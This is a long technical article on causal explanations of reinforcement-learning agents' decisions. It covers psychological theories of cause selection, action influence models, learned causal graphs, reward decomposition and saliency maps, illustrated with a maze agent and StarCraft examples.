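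The formula fits earlier experiments in which the normality of one cause affected ratings of another. Kominsky and colleagues (2015) described a game in which Alex wins if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a stated number. He gets heads and rolls a 12. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin if he had needed more than 11, where the formula gives the coin 0.51, than if he had needed more than 2, where it gives 0.99. When either the coin or the dice could win the game, the difficulty of the roll didn't affect the coin's rating, and the formula gives the coin 0.5 in both cases.

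Other theories can explain much of the evidence so far. For example, people may want to blame those who break rules, which would lead them to name the professor. But the formula also predicts that breaking a rule makes someone seem *less* of a cause when either of two actions would have been enough. Suppose a motion detector goes off if at least one person is in a room, and Suzy and Billy enter together. Billy should seem less of a cause if he wasn't supposed to be there, whereas a desire to blame him would make him seem more of one. Icard and colleagues tested the prediction in two experiments, and people's judgments agreed with it.

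Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, compared this formula with a competing theory while controlling for what the people in the stories knew. Their results favoured the formula, but when an action's outcome was a matter of chance, it no longer mattered how usual the action was. This is a reason for caution with agents with stochastic policies, since a guard might make such an agent more likely to turn back without guaranteeing it.

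### Correlation across imagined cases

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, also start from imagined alternatives but score them differently. They argue that people imagine situations that are both likely and close to what happened. For each variable, a person keeps the actual value with probability $s$ and otherwise draws a new one according to its usual frequency. Suppose guards are near 10% of the time, and one was near in the actual case. With $s = 0.5$, a person would then imagine a guard in $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1$, or 55%, of cases.

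The strength of a cause is then, in simple cases, the correlation between the cause and the event across everything the person imagines. If $g$ and $n$ are the shares of imagined cases with a guard near and with the shield off, the correlations in the original maze are

$$r(G) = \sqrt{\frac{n(1-g)}{1-gn}} \qquad r(N) = \sqrt{\frac{g(1-n)}{1-gn}}$$

With $s = 0$, $g$ and $n$ are the real frequencies, and the correlations are 0.94 for the guard and 0.10 for the shield. Quillien and Lucas found that $s = 0.73$ fitted their experiments best, and with that value the correlations are 0.95 for the guard and 0.28 for the shield. In the either-fact version with $s = 0$, they are 0.10 for the guard and 0.94 for the shield.

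Quillien and Lucas compared both scores with nine sets of earlier data. In one, people judged how much each state that Joe Biden won in 2020 had caused him to win the presidency. In others, they judged how far individual team members were to blame or responsible for a team's result. The correlation did well on all nine, but so did the necessity and sufficiency score and the correlation with $s = 0$.

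One pattern in these data does count against Icard and colleagues' formula. Morris and colleagues (2019) and O'Neill and colleagues (2021) varied the probabilities of two events. When either event was enough for the outcome, people rated one of them higher if the *other* was unlikely. The formula can't produce this effect, because in such cases a cause's score is its own probability. If the shield in the either-fact maze were off 50% of the time instead of 90%, the guard's score would stay at 0.1, but its correlation with $s = 0$ would rise from 0.10 to 0.30. The dice and coin experiment had not shown this effect, so it may be small or depend on the task.

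Two causes often aren't enough to tell the theories apart, so Quillien and Lucas ran four experiments with three or more possible causes. They report that their theory fitted people's judgments better than the alternatives. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) later tested a new model, the Exogenous Sampler, on a realistic situation with probabilistic causes, some close to the effect and some further back. The model did as well as the leading models and also specified the mental steps behind the judgments.

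For an agent like the maze agent, with two independent causes, an explainer doesn't need to settle this. For any $s$ below 1, both scores favour the rarer fact if the agent needs both facts and the more common one if either is enough. The theories differ on how strong the preference is and on some more complicated cases.

### What the listener can do with the answer

People may prefer certain causes because hearing about them is useful. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) treats an explanation as a message from a speaker to a listener who will have to act on it. A good explanation leads the listener to better choices than they would have made without it.

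Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener plans to do. Harding and colleagues propose a *manipulation game* for these cases. The listener chooses one variable and then faces randomly drawn situations, with more common situations drawn more often. The listener scores a point whenever changing that variable would change whether the event happens.

Suppose a watcher sees the agent turn back with a guard near and the shield off, but doesn't know how the agent works. The agent might react only to guards, only to its shield, only to both together, or to either one, and the watcher considers these four rules equally likely. The explanation "because a guard was near" excludes the rule that only the shield matters. Across the three remaining rules, choosing the guard wins two-thirds of the time on average and choosing the shield one-third, so the watcher chooses the guard. In the original maze,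 that choice wins whenever the shield is off, which is 90% of the time. If the explainer had named the shield, the watcher would have chosen it and won 10% of the time.

In the either-fact version, changing the guard makes a difference only when the shield is on (10% of the time), while changing the shield makes a difference whenever no guard is near (90% of the time). So the explainer should name the shield. The pattern is the same as before, but it comes from usefulness rather than assumptions about how people imagine alternatives.

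The game also makes precise the idea that good explanations cite *stable* causes, which keep making a difference when other conditions change. In the original maze, the guard is the more stable cause because the shield is nearly always off. Even a rare cause can be stable in this sense.

When the speaker does know the listener's plans, those plans can override the usual choice of cause. In one of Harding and colleagues' examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. Bob, who lives nearby and is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof, asks why it happened. Naming either cause would rule out one of the causal structures he considers possible, but only the thatch helps him decide about his roof. Similarly, a player who controls the agent's shield but can't move the guards may find "its shield was off" more useful, even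 though the guard scores higher on every measure above.

Listeners can also draw conclusions from which cause a speaker mentions. Harding and colleagues cite experiments in which people who knew which cause was normal inferred whether both causes had been needed or either was enough. A watcher who knows that guards are rare and hears only about the guard could infer that the shield alone would not have made the agent turn back, because otherwise a helpful speaker would have named the shield. This inference goes wrong if a program chooses causes by another rule, such as always naming the largest object on the screen.

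### When to mention both

The same reasoning shows when naming one cause isn't enough. Bob comes home to find some of his milk gone. He knows that Charlie, Dana or both took it, and he wants to confront whoever did. In fact, both did. If the speaker names only Charlie, Bob can't tell whether Dana took some too. In Harding and colleagues' scoring, Bob gets 1 point for confronting both and 0 for confronting only one. If he first thought the three possibilities were equally likely, hearing only about Charlie leaves him equally likely to confront Charlie alone or both, so he can expect half a point. Hearing both names gets him the full point. The longer answer is therefore better unless the speaker loses more than half a point for giving it.

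That drawback matters less than what Bob already believes. If Dana usually takes his food and Charlie rarely does, Bob already assumes that Dana did it. Hearing "Charlie took some" then leads him to suspect both, so naming Dana too adds little.

The either-fact maze has the same structure as the missing milk. A watcher who hears only that the shield was off might switch it on, but the agent would still turn back because of the guard. Someone who wants to change what the agent does here therefore needs both facts.

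In the original maze, a well-informed listener can learn more from a single cause. Suppose the watcher knows the rule and the engineer's button. If they hear that the agent turned back *because* a guard was near, they can work out that the shield was off, since otherwise the guard would not have been a cause. They could also work out that a guard was near if the only cause they heard was that the shield was off.

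A listener who doesn't know the rule may draw the wrong conclusion from what the speaker leaves out. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, Bob is late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she says, "because you were late." Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, but her answer still helps him because he infers that the birthday doesn't matter. She would have mentioned it if it did. Harding and colleagues treat this as a counterexample to Halpern and Pearl's definition, which rules out explanations that the listener already knows. Similarly, a watcher who hears only about the guard may conclude that the agent would have turned back even with its shield on. If the watcher will rely on that conclusion, the explainer should add "with its shield off", even though the shield scores poorly as a cause.

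### Whose idea of normal?

All these methods require information about what is normal, which an agent's policy doesn't contain. Throughout the table, the agent follows the same rule, $A = G \times N$, and turns back when a guard is near and the shield is off. Only the usual frequencies change. Each cell gives the guard's figure first, and the correlations use $s = 0$.

| Guard near | Shield off | Necessity and sufficiency | Correlation | Named cause |
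|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.99, 0.19 | 0.94, 0.10 | Guard |
| 50% | 90% | 0.95, 0.55 | 0.90, 0.30 | Guard |
| 90% | 90% | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.69, 0.69 | Tie |
| 99% | 90% | 0.90, 0.99 | 0.29, 0.95 | Shield |
| 90% | 20% | 0.28, 0.98 | 0.16, 0.94 | Shield |

The last row could describe the agent's training. Designers might fill the training mazes with guards to give the agent enough practice, and leave the shield on most of the time. For the same turn by the same policy, an explainer who took frequencies from the training data would name the shield, while one who took them from the maze the player sees would name the guard.

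For a player, the frequencies in the player's maze are the better choice because the player will use the answer there. The training frequencies suit an engineer who wants to know why the agent behaves differently in a new setting than in training. A player may also have the wrong idea of what is normal, for example after a tutorial full of guards. Choosing causes by the player's expectations would then favour the shield, which rarely makes a difference in the real maze. The explainer can avoid this by including the frequency in the answer, as in "a guard was near, which is rare here."

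Normal can also mean working as intended. Suppose the designer intended the shield to be on at all times, so its being off is a fault. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case, in which flowers die in hot weather because a neighbour doesn't water them. The equation has the same form as the maze agent's, with the heat in place of the guard and the missing water in place of the missing shield. Some philosophers deny that a failure to act can ever be a cause. Others say the neighbour caused the flowers to die only if he was supposed to water them, for example because he had promised to. Each view corresponds to a different ranking of the same worlds. Halpern and Hitchcock also cite evidence that people's causal judgments respond to norms about how machines should work, so a designer may well say that the agent turned back because its shield was off.

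There is no agreed way to combine rules with frequencies. Icard and colleagues assume that both affect how readily people imagine something, but don't specify how. In their formula, the shield would score higher than the guard only if the designer's rule lowered the weight of "shield off" from 0.9 to below 0.1, making it harder to imagine than a guard. The pen experiment with reversed frequencies suggests that rules can have a large effect, but it was about people who knew the rule and broke it.

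Even simple frequencies depend on what the explainer counts. A guard might be near in 10% of time steps but appear at some point in 95% of rooms. If the shield is off in 90% of time steps and 90% of rooms, counting steps favours mentioning the guard, while counting rooms favours mentioning the shield. The frequencies also depend on whether the explainer counts only this agent's experience or also that of other agents in the same game. Halpern and Hitchcock note that it is similarly an open question whether we compare a person's behaviour with their own habits or with those of a wider group.

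The agent's own actions can also change the frequencies. If it learns to avoid corridors with guards, it will meet fewer of them, and the next guard to appear will score higher as a cause, even if the agent reacts to guards as before. The simple formulas also assume that guards and the shield vary independently. If the agent usually switches its shield on when it hears a guard coming, an explainer has to imagine changing one fact while keeping the other fixed, because correlations in the game's records would mix up their effects.

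## Explaining an agent when the variables already have names

Unlike the maze agent, a trained neural network doesn't come with the named variables, equation and known frequencies that an explainer needs. The easiest real cases are games and control tasks whose state is already a short list of quantities, such as the number of workers in a base or the angle of a rocket. Madumal, Miller and colleagues developed a method for such cases in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020), and much of the later work extends it or objects to it.

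The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the war game StarCraft II. The agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines, and attack. Nine variables describe its situation, including its numbers of workers, depots, barracks and army units.

### Arrows that belong to actions

An *action influence model* is a structural causal model in which each arrow belongs to an action. A variable can have several equations, one for each action that affects it. For example, the number of army units $A_n$ depends on the numbers of depots $S$ and barracks $B$ only when the agent trains marines:

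$$A_n = F_{A_n,\ \text{train marines}}(S, B)$$

Building a depot uses a different equation, which gives the number of depots from the number of workers. The *reward variables* are those with no outgoing arrows. In this game they are the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

Madumal and colleagues draw the arrows by hand and use data to fit the equations. During training, their program stores every step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It then samples stored steps at random and uses each one to update only the equations for the action taken in it. For example, a step in which the agent built a depot is used to update the depot equation but not the marine equation. Linear regression was good enough for most tasks. In StarCraft, a small neural network took 23 times as long to fit as linear regression and predicted slightly worse.

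### From the whole chain to a short answer

To explain why the agent built a depot, the method starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows until it reaches the rewards:

depots → army units → enemy units and buildings destroyed

The complete explanation lists all of these variables with their current values. Long chains could overwhelm a listener, so Madumal and colleagues define a *minimally complete* explanation, which keeps only the first variable, the reward variables, and the variables just before the rewards. They keep the end of the chain because psychologists have found that goals matter most when people explain actions, and the start because it gives the immediate reason for acting. A chain of six variables would lose its second, third and fourth, but the depot chain is too short to lose any.

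For the contrastive version, suppose someone asks why the agent built a depot and not barracks. The agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units, and it has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. The method constructs a second state in which building barracks would have been the better choice. This state differs from the actual one only in having 3 depots instead of 1.

The program then fills in a template to answer that building a depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. Oddly, this answer leaves out the comparison that the method found. "It has only one depot, and with three it would have built barracks" is shorter and includes a claim the listener can check.

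The definitions also have gaps that anyone implementing the method will find. The formula for the contrast requires the two sets of values to overlap, but the text and the example keep the values that differ. The procedure for building the second state holds the variables before the alternative action at their current values and simulates those after it. This doesn't seem to turn 1 depot into 3, which the paper describes as the optimal or maximum value at that moment.

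### How well the equations predict the agent

Madumal and colleagues checked the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. The program calculates how much each equation would change its variable, and predicts the action that would cause the largest change. This assumes the agent does whatever has the biggest effect.

The predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft. In four other tasks, the best equations were right between 69.7% and 86.0% of the time. Accuracy was lowest, at 56.9%, in BipedalWalker, a walking-robot task with 14 variables. The robot's actions are continuous amounts, while an action influence model requires a list of separate actions.

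Interpreting such figures requires knowing how varied the agent's behaviour is. Someone who always predicts that the maze agent will go on is right 91% of the time, but wrong every time it turns back and a watcher would ask why. The figures also don't measure whether people learn anything from the explanations, which Madumal and colleagues tested with 120 participants.

### What the method doesn't explain

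Keeping only the two ends of a chain is a fixed rule that does not depend on what is normal or what the listener knows. Madumal and colleagues state that they assume nothing about the listener. Cutting the middle may also make an explanation worse. People in Pacer and Lombrozo's experiments showed no clear preference for shorter chains, and Zemla and colleagues found that people object less to complex explanations when they describe mechanisms. A newcomer to StarCraft who hears that depots help to destroy enemy buildings will wonder how. The link through army units explains this, but in a longer chain the rule might have removed it.

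A more serious problem is that the equations describe the game, not the agent's policy. Given the same state and equations, an agent that builds depots at random would get the same explanation as one that had learned to build them at the right moment. The method explains what the action can lead to, but not what in the state made the network choose it.

Finally, somebody has to supply the graph. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Goldman and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the method's strong assumptions, along with separate actions and end points for the chains.

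### Bringing in the policy

Madumal and the same co-authors raised the second problem in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where they write that their earlier explanations show "why an action would be a good idea", but not why the agent chose it. To address this, they train a surrogate model, a decision tree, on the agent's stored states and actions. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state and ends in an action. To keep the tree readable, they allow it no more end points than the agent has actions.

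The trees predicted the agents better than the equations did in all six tasks, although the gain in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, was tiny. The first column of percentages gives the best result from three ways of fitting the equations.

| Task | Equations | Small tree | Unlimited tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
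| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| StarCraft | 94.7% | 97.4% | 86.0% |

A small tree can score well and still miss a cause. The maze agent has two actions, so its tree would have two end points and room for one question. "Is a guard near?" predicts the agent's action correctly 99% of the time, failing only when a guard is near and the shield is on. An explanation from this tree would never mention the shield, so a player who relied on it would not know that switching the shield on makes the agent go on.

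Combining the tree with the causal graph creates another gap. The method keeps a variable only if the tree tested it and it lies on the chain from the action to the reward. In one example, the tree tests the numbers of army units and barracks before it chooses to build a depot. Barracks don't lie on the depot's chain, so the explanation cites only the army units and the goal. But in the paper's contrastive example, the choice depends on the number of barracks, since the tree builds a depot if there are 3 and barracks if there are 2 or fewer. The filter can therefore remove a fact that passes the but-for test for the tree's choice, because the variables a choice depends on aren't necessarily the ones the action affects.

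The word "distal" refers to a later action that the current one makes possible. Psychologists speak of an *opportunity chain* when A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from yesterday's storm makes ice possible, and someone slips on the ice. In StarCraft, the agent has to build barracks before it can train marines. Madumal and his co-authors added such chains after noticing how often people mention an agent's future actions when explaining its behavior. They train a recurrent neural network to predict the next action in the chain from a sequence of recent states and actions. A typical explanation is that the agent trains marines because it has fewer than the optimal 18 army units, that training them enables it to attack, and that its goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings.

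The network learns which action tends to follow another, but one action can follow another without being enabled by it. For example, the maze agent might usually pick up a coin after turning back, even though it could have picked one up without turning back. To show that A enables B, an explainer has to check that B would have been unavailable without A. The rules of the game establish this for barracks and marines, because a player can't train marines without a barracks.

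Nashed and colleagues build a causal model of the calculation that produces the policy. One version links the features of the state to the action. Another uses the equations of value iteration to link the rewards, the probabilities of moving between states, and the estimated values to the action. Value iteration is a standard way to calculate the best policy when the rules of the environment are known. They then apply the Halpern-Pearl definition, so that "a guard was near" and "capture is penalized" can both count as causes of the same action.

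For example, suppose a guard is near and the shield is off. The guard catches the agent 80% of the time if the agent keeps going and 20% of the time if it turns back. The agent loses 10 points if it is caught, turning back wastes time worth 1 point, and the agent can expect to collect more coins if it keeps going.

| Expected points from | Turning back | Going on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | −2 | −8 | +6 |
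| Lost time | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Coins | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Total | 0 | −3 | +3 |

Turning back is better by 3 points. If the penalty for capture were only 1 point, the totals would be 1.8 for turning back and 4.2 for going on, so the agent would go on. The size of the penalty therefore passes the but-for test.

Nashed and colleagues' method is exact for problems with a fixed number of steps, and they offer approximations for others. It suits programs that calculate a policy from known rules. A network trained by trial and error never carries out value iteration, so the causal model may describe a different calculation that only gives similar results.

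### Letting the data draw the graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) also starts from named variables, but uses a program to find the arrows instead of relying on a hand-drawn graph. The program draws an arrow from one variable to another only if the first variable's current value helps to predict the second's next value once all the other current values and the action are known. It then fits an equation for each variable with a small neural network whose weights show how much each input matters under a given action. Dropping the small weights leaves an action influence model that also works for continuous actions.

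To explain an action, the program simulates several steps ahead with the agent's policy and highlights every path from the current state to the rewards the user cares about. In a StarCraft task with six variables, where the agent earns a point for each marine, the resulting chain showed that the agent built depots because it needed them before it could build barracks and because they raised the number of marines it could support.

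Yu and colleagues tried the method in an environment they had filled with misleading correlations, and it recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies. It recovered 90.0% when they skipped the tests and relied on the weights alone, and 97.0% when they ran a separate search for each action.

They also used the model to simulate games in which they trained the agent's policy. The agents did almost as well as those trained with ordinary, densely connected models. Yu and colleagues argue that using the same model to train the agent and explain its decisions makes the explanations more faithful. This is an advantage over a graph drawn afterwards, since the model's predictions about the effects of each action shaped the policy. But the policy is a separate network that doesn't use the graph to choose actions, so it may have learned a shortcut that works in the simulated games for reasons the chain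 doesn't show.

Independence tests become slow as the number of variables grows. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) avoids them. For each ordered pair of variables A and B, the program fits a model that predicts the change in B from the current values of the other variables. It then raises A by a standard amount, holds the rest fixed, and records how the prediction shifts. It draws an arrow from A to B if the middle 95% of these estimated effects all have the same sign. In a task with 14 variables, this took half a second, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two methods based on independence tests.

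Zhang and colleagues also drop the link between arrows and actions, and use arrows to connect counts of units instead. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game, many units act at once, and an arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" would only state the obvious. A raw state of this game consists of $16 \times 16 \times 27 = 6{,}912$ numbers, so experts first had to choose which counts to track. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, experts propose variables separately, debate them while reviewing replays, and then vote, with each vote weighted by the expert's confidence. If experts with confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 vote yes, no and yes, the variable scores $1.5/2.0 = 0.75$.

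One graph summarises the agent's play as a whole, and another describes a single moment. In one such moment, the agent was building barracks while its opponent produced a strong unit called a Heavy. The graph for that moment had arrows from the agent's barracks to its Ranged units, and from those units to fewer enemy Heavies. A few steps later, a Ranged unit from the new barracks destroyed the enemy Heavy.

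To test the graphs for single moments, Zhang and colleagues predicted the agent's action from the variables with arrows into it.

| Task | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The advantage over a decision tree is largest in the most complex task. However, the test included only moments for which the graph gave the action at least one cause, so the figures don't cover moments the graph can't explain. The graphs in this test also contained the agent's actions as variables, whereas the MicroRTS graphs people later used connected counts of units. Zhang and colleagues say the graphs are surrogates for the policy's behaviour and don't recover what the network calculates.

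They then recruited eight experienced players of strategy games. When the players could see the graph for the moment in question, they got 8 of 8 prediction questions right. Without it, but with earlier states and a score for each feature's contribution, they got 4 of 8. If all the answers were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, but they weren't fully independent, because each player worked under both conditions. One question asked which type of the agent's units an increase in enemy Heavies would affect first, which a player could answer by reading an arrow in the graph. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

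### Explanations without a causal graph

Some methods explain an action by its consequences without any arrows. *Reward decomposition* splits the reward into named parts before training and has the agent learn a separate value for each. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe how one then compares two actions by subtracting these values part by part. If $Q_c$ is the value that comes from part $c$ of the reward, such as the cost of capture, the advantage of action $a$ over action $b$ on that part is

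$$Q_c(s, a) - Q_c(s, b)$$

The last column of the table of expected points above is such a comparison. With many parts the list becomes long, so researchers also use a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Turning back has disadvantages of 1 and 2 points, or 3 in total. Its advantage from avoiding capture is 6 points, so "it is less likely to be caught" is enough to explain the choice.

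This rule for shortening is better justified than keeping the two ends of a chain, because the parts it keeps are enough to decide the choice. If the agent picks its actions by adding up the learned values, these parts are also numbers it really uses. But the answer doesn't mention the guard or the shield, and the method can't be applied to an agent already trained with a single reward.

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) lets the user ask why an agent takes one route instead of another, for example why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method adds a bonus to the value of the actions the user proposes, so that the agent's usual way of choosing actions tends to follow the user's route. The bonus fades with distance from the current state.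 A simulation then runs both routes, and classifiers translate the results into events such as "next to a trap" or "in the forest". The explanation lists the events that occur only on the agent's route. In a pilot survey, the 82 participants tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action.

Simulating the other route needs no graph, but it is still an intervention on the agent's actions, so the answer describes what those actions would lead to, though not how one event brings about the next. The simplest version also follows only the most likely path, which can hide a risk. In the maze, going on leads to capture 80% of the time, so capture appears on the path. If the figure were 40%, the most likely path would not include capture, and the explanation would leave out the danger the agent was avoiding. Van der Waa and colleagues note that one can model all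 the possible paths instead.

### Choosing a method

An explainer should find out which question the person is asking before choosing any of these tools. If the named variables are the policy's own inputs, the but-for test is still the simplest way to find what in the state made the agent act. With nine variables and one altered value for each, there are only $2^9 - 1 = 511$ combinations to try. The but-for test is run on the agent itself and needs no surrogate or model of the game. The explainer only has to make sure that the altered states could occur.

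Explaining what an action was for requires a model of the game, a simulator, or a decomposed reward. If the rules of the game are known, drawing the causal graph's arrows by hand is safer than estimating them from data, because the rules already specify relationships such as barracks training marines. If the rules aren't known, a program can propose a graph, but someone who knows the game should check it before anyone uses it in an explanation.

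*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports a user study in which people often preferred complete explanations of a policy to contrastive ones. The complete explanations never did worse, as long as they were a reasonable size. With only a few variables, the complete explanation may be short enough to give without cutting it down to a contrast.

### Signs that the graph is wrong

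Missing arrows are easy to spot if you know the domain. In Yu and colleagues' marine-building task, the program found no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers collect money in StarCraft. The agent had rarely tried building more workers, so the data contained too little evidence of the effect. When Yu and colleagues left out the independence tests, the program instead found an implausible arrow, which implied that the number of depots grows simply because time passes.

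Arrows that point the wrong way in effect are more dangerous, because they can look convincing. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a hidden variable $u$ that affects both the action and the result produces them. What one observes after an action $a$, and what would happen if one imposed it, are

$$P(\text{caught} \mid a) = \sum_u P(\text{caught} \mid a, u)\,P(u \mid a)$$

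$$P(\text{caught} \mid do(a)) = \sum_u P(\text{caught} \mid a, u)\,P(u)$$

Suppose an explainer forgets to include the guard among the maze variables and looks at records in which the shield is off. The agent turns back only when a guard is near, and is then caught 20% of the time. It goes on only when no guard is near, and is never caught. In these records, turning back appears to get the agent caught. But a guard is near 10% of the time, and if someone imposed each action regardless of the guard, the agent would be caught 2% of the time when turning back and 8% of the time when going on.

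To fix this, the explainer needs the guard in its list of variables, and it also needs data from early in training, when the agent still tried everything, or from runs with some random actions. The trained agent never goes on when a guard is near and its shield is off, so its records don't show what would happen if it did.

Another check is to raise the threshold and see which arrows remain. When Zhang and colleagues required the middle 99% of the estimates to agree instead of 95%, their overall graph lost three arrows, including both arrows between the agent's Heavy and Ranged units. One of the eight players had been confused by this pair in the graph of a single moment, because each type seemed to reduce the other, until the experimenter explained it as a trade-off in production. But a stricter threshold can also remove true arrows. Going from 90% to 95% had already removed the arrow from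 the agent's base to its workers and the one from the enemy's barracks to its Heavies, though the rules of the game guarantee both links. Stable explanations can also be wrong. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their causal explainer gives explanations that are 82% more stable, but an explainer that leaves out the guard could make the same mistake every time.

Good performance doesn't show that the graph is right either. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) withdrew an earlier claim that a causal model had made an agent's choices 36 times safer. That model had learned a graph with no arrows, and the task had tested only how well models extrapolate to new action values. Inspecting the graph and comparing the model with one that has no causal structure would reveal this kind of failure. In the corrected experiments, the choice of variables mattered more than whether the model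 explicitly treated actions as interventions. When the program had to learn the variables itself, the causal model did worse than models without a graph.

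## Turning pixels into causes a person can recognise

The action influence models and causal graphs described so far start from named variables, such as the number of barracks. Pixels have no such names, so although we can still run the but-for test on them, the answers are no use to a person.

### Why pixels make poor variables

Suppose the maze agent sees a single grey frame in which a guard is an 8 by 8 block of dark pixels, and its network detects a guard when at least 40 of those 64 pixels are dark. A guard is near, the shield is off, and the agent turns back. An explainer lightens one of the guard's pixels and runs the policy again. The agent still turns back because 63 dark pixels remain. The same happens for every other pixel, so no single pixel passes the but-for test.

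Lightening any 25 of the 64 pixels changes the action, and lightening fewer is not enough. There are about $4 \times 10^{17}$ such sets of 25, and each is a separate minimal cause under Halpern's modified definition. Each pixel has a degree of responsibility of 1/25. All of this is correct, but a person can be told the same thing more simply as "a guard was near".

The trouble is that neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so either can make up for the other, like the guard and the shield in the version of the maze where either fact is enough. Searching larger sets doesn't help much. An explainer could test all 398 million pairs of an Atari agent's inputs, and then all 3.7 trillion sets of three, and still find no cause.

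Motion is a further problem because it exists only across frames. If a ball is in column 40 in one frame and column 43 in the next, it is moving right, but no single number represents that. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that an agent that has learned to use a ball's velocity needs earlier frames as well as the current one.

Finally, altering pixels usually makes an image that never appears in the game. The network was not trained on guards with 25 light speckles, so its response to one may reveal little about how it plays. Covering a region with a grey square has a similar drawback, because the square adds its own colour and edges. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of a grey square that might make an image classifier more confident that a picture shows an elephant.

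Researchers have therefore looked for something larger than a pixel to change or to cite. Among the works that explain single actions, Saulières counts 54 that do so by finding which features of the state mattered:

- 32 produce saliency maps, which mark the important parts of an image.
- 15 use general-purpose scoring methods, mostly SHAP, which divides the credit for a choice among the features by a rule from game theory. A few use LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the agent's behaviour around one state.
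- 5 generate a counterfactual state.
- 2 do something else.

Forty-seven of the 54 score parts of the unaltered input, and only five show an altered state in which the agent would have acted differently.

### Marking places on the screen

The saliency maps that take the least compute use gradients. If $f$ is the network's output for an action and $x_i$ is one pixel, the map shows $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the effect of a tiny change in that pixel. With a sharp threshold like the one for the guard, this effect is zero for every pixel. Other maps come from *attention* modules, parts of the network that weight some regions of the image more than others. Most attention modules have to be in the network when it is trained.

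Greydanus and colleagues instead blurred one small region at a time. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels, which makes its position less certain without adding a new object. Their score for the region around pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

where $I$ is the original frame, $I'_{ij}$ is the frame with that region blurred, and $\pi_u$ lists the network's raw scores for the actions, before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose the maze agent's scores are 2 for turning back and 0 for going on, and blurring the guard changes them to 0.5 and 1. The region then scores $\frac{1}{2}(1.5^2 + 1^2) = 1.625$. They tested every fifth pixel in each direction on frames of 80 by 80, so a map needs 256 altered frames instead of 6,400.

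The score has some odd properties. If a blur raised both of the agent's raw scores by 1, the region would score 1, although the probabilities of the two actions would not change at all. Squaring also removes the sign, so a region that supported the action looks the same as one that opposed it. (A later method, SARFA, tries to count only the effects that are relevant to the chosen action.)

The hint-pixel test is the best evidence that these maps can find a real cause, because the researchers knew the cause in advance. Greydanus and colleagues encoded a strong agent's preferred action in a few pixels at the top of each frame. They trained one set of agents to copy the strong agent with these hints available, and a control set with random values in the same pixels. They couldn't tell the two sets apart by watching them play, but in all three games the maps clearly showed which agents relied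 on the hints.

A saliency map is more open to interpretation when we don't already know what the agent relies on. Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted almost nothing but the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to this opponent. But to make the map they blurred only the current frame, and the agent had a memory of earlier ones. An agent that had worked out the ball's path from those earlier frames would produce the same map, and for such an agent "the ball was coming in low" could be a good causal explanation.

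### Learning which regions to keep

A second group of methods trains a separate network to produce the map. Shi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, start from a trained agent, freeze it, and record 50,000 of its decisions. Their new network looks at a frame $s$ and outputs a mask $g(s)$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the frame by the mask darkens everything outside the chosen region. Training then minimises, over the recorded decisions,

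$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(g(s) \odot s) - a \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert g(s) \rVert_1$$

where $f$ is the agent, $a$ is its original action, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term penalises masks that change the action, and the second penalises large masks. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the visible region and so gives a rough ranking. In a driving simulator, the mask retreated to the inner sides of the lane markings and to the nearby parts of them.

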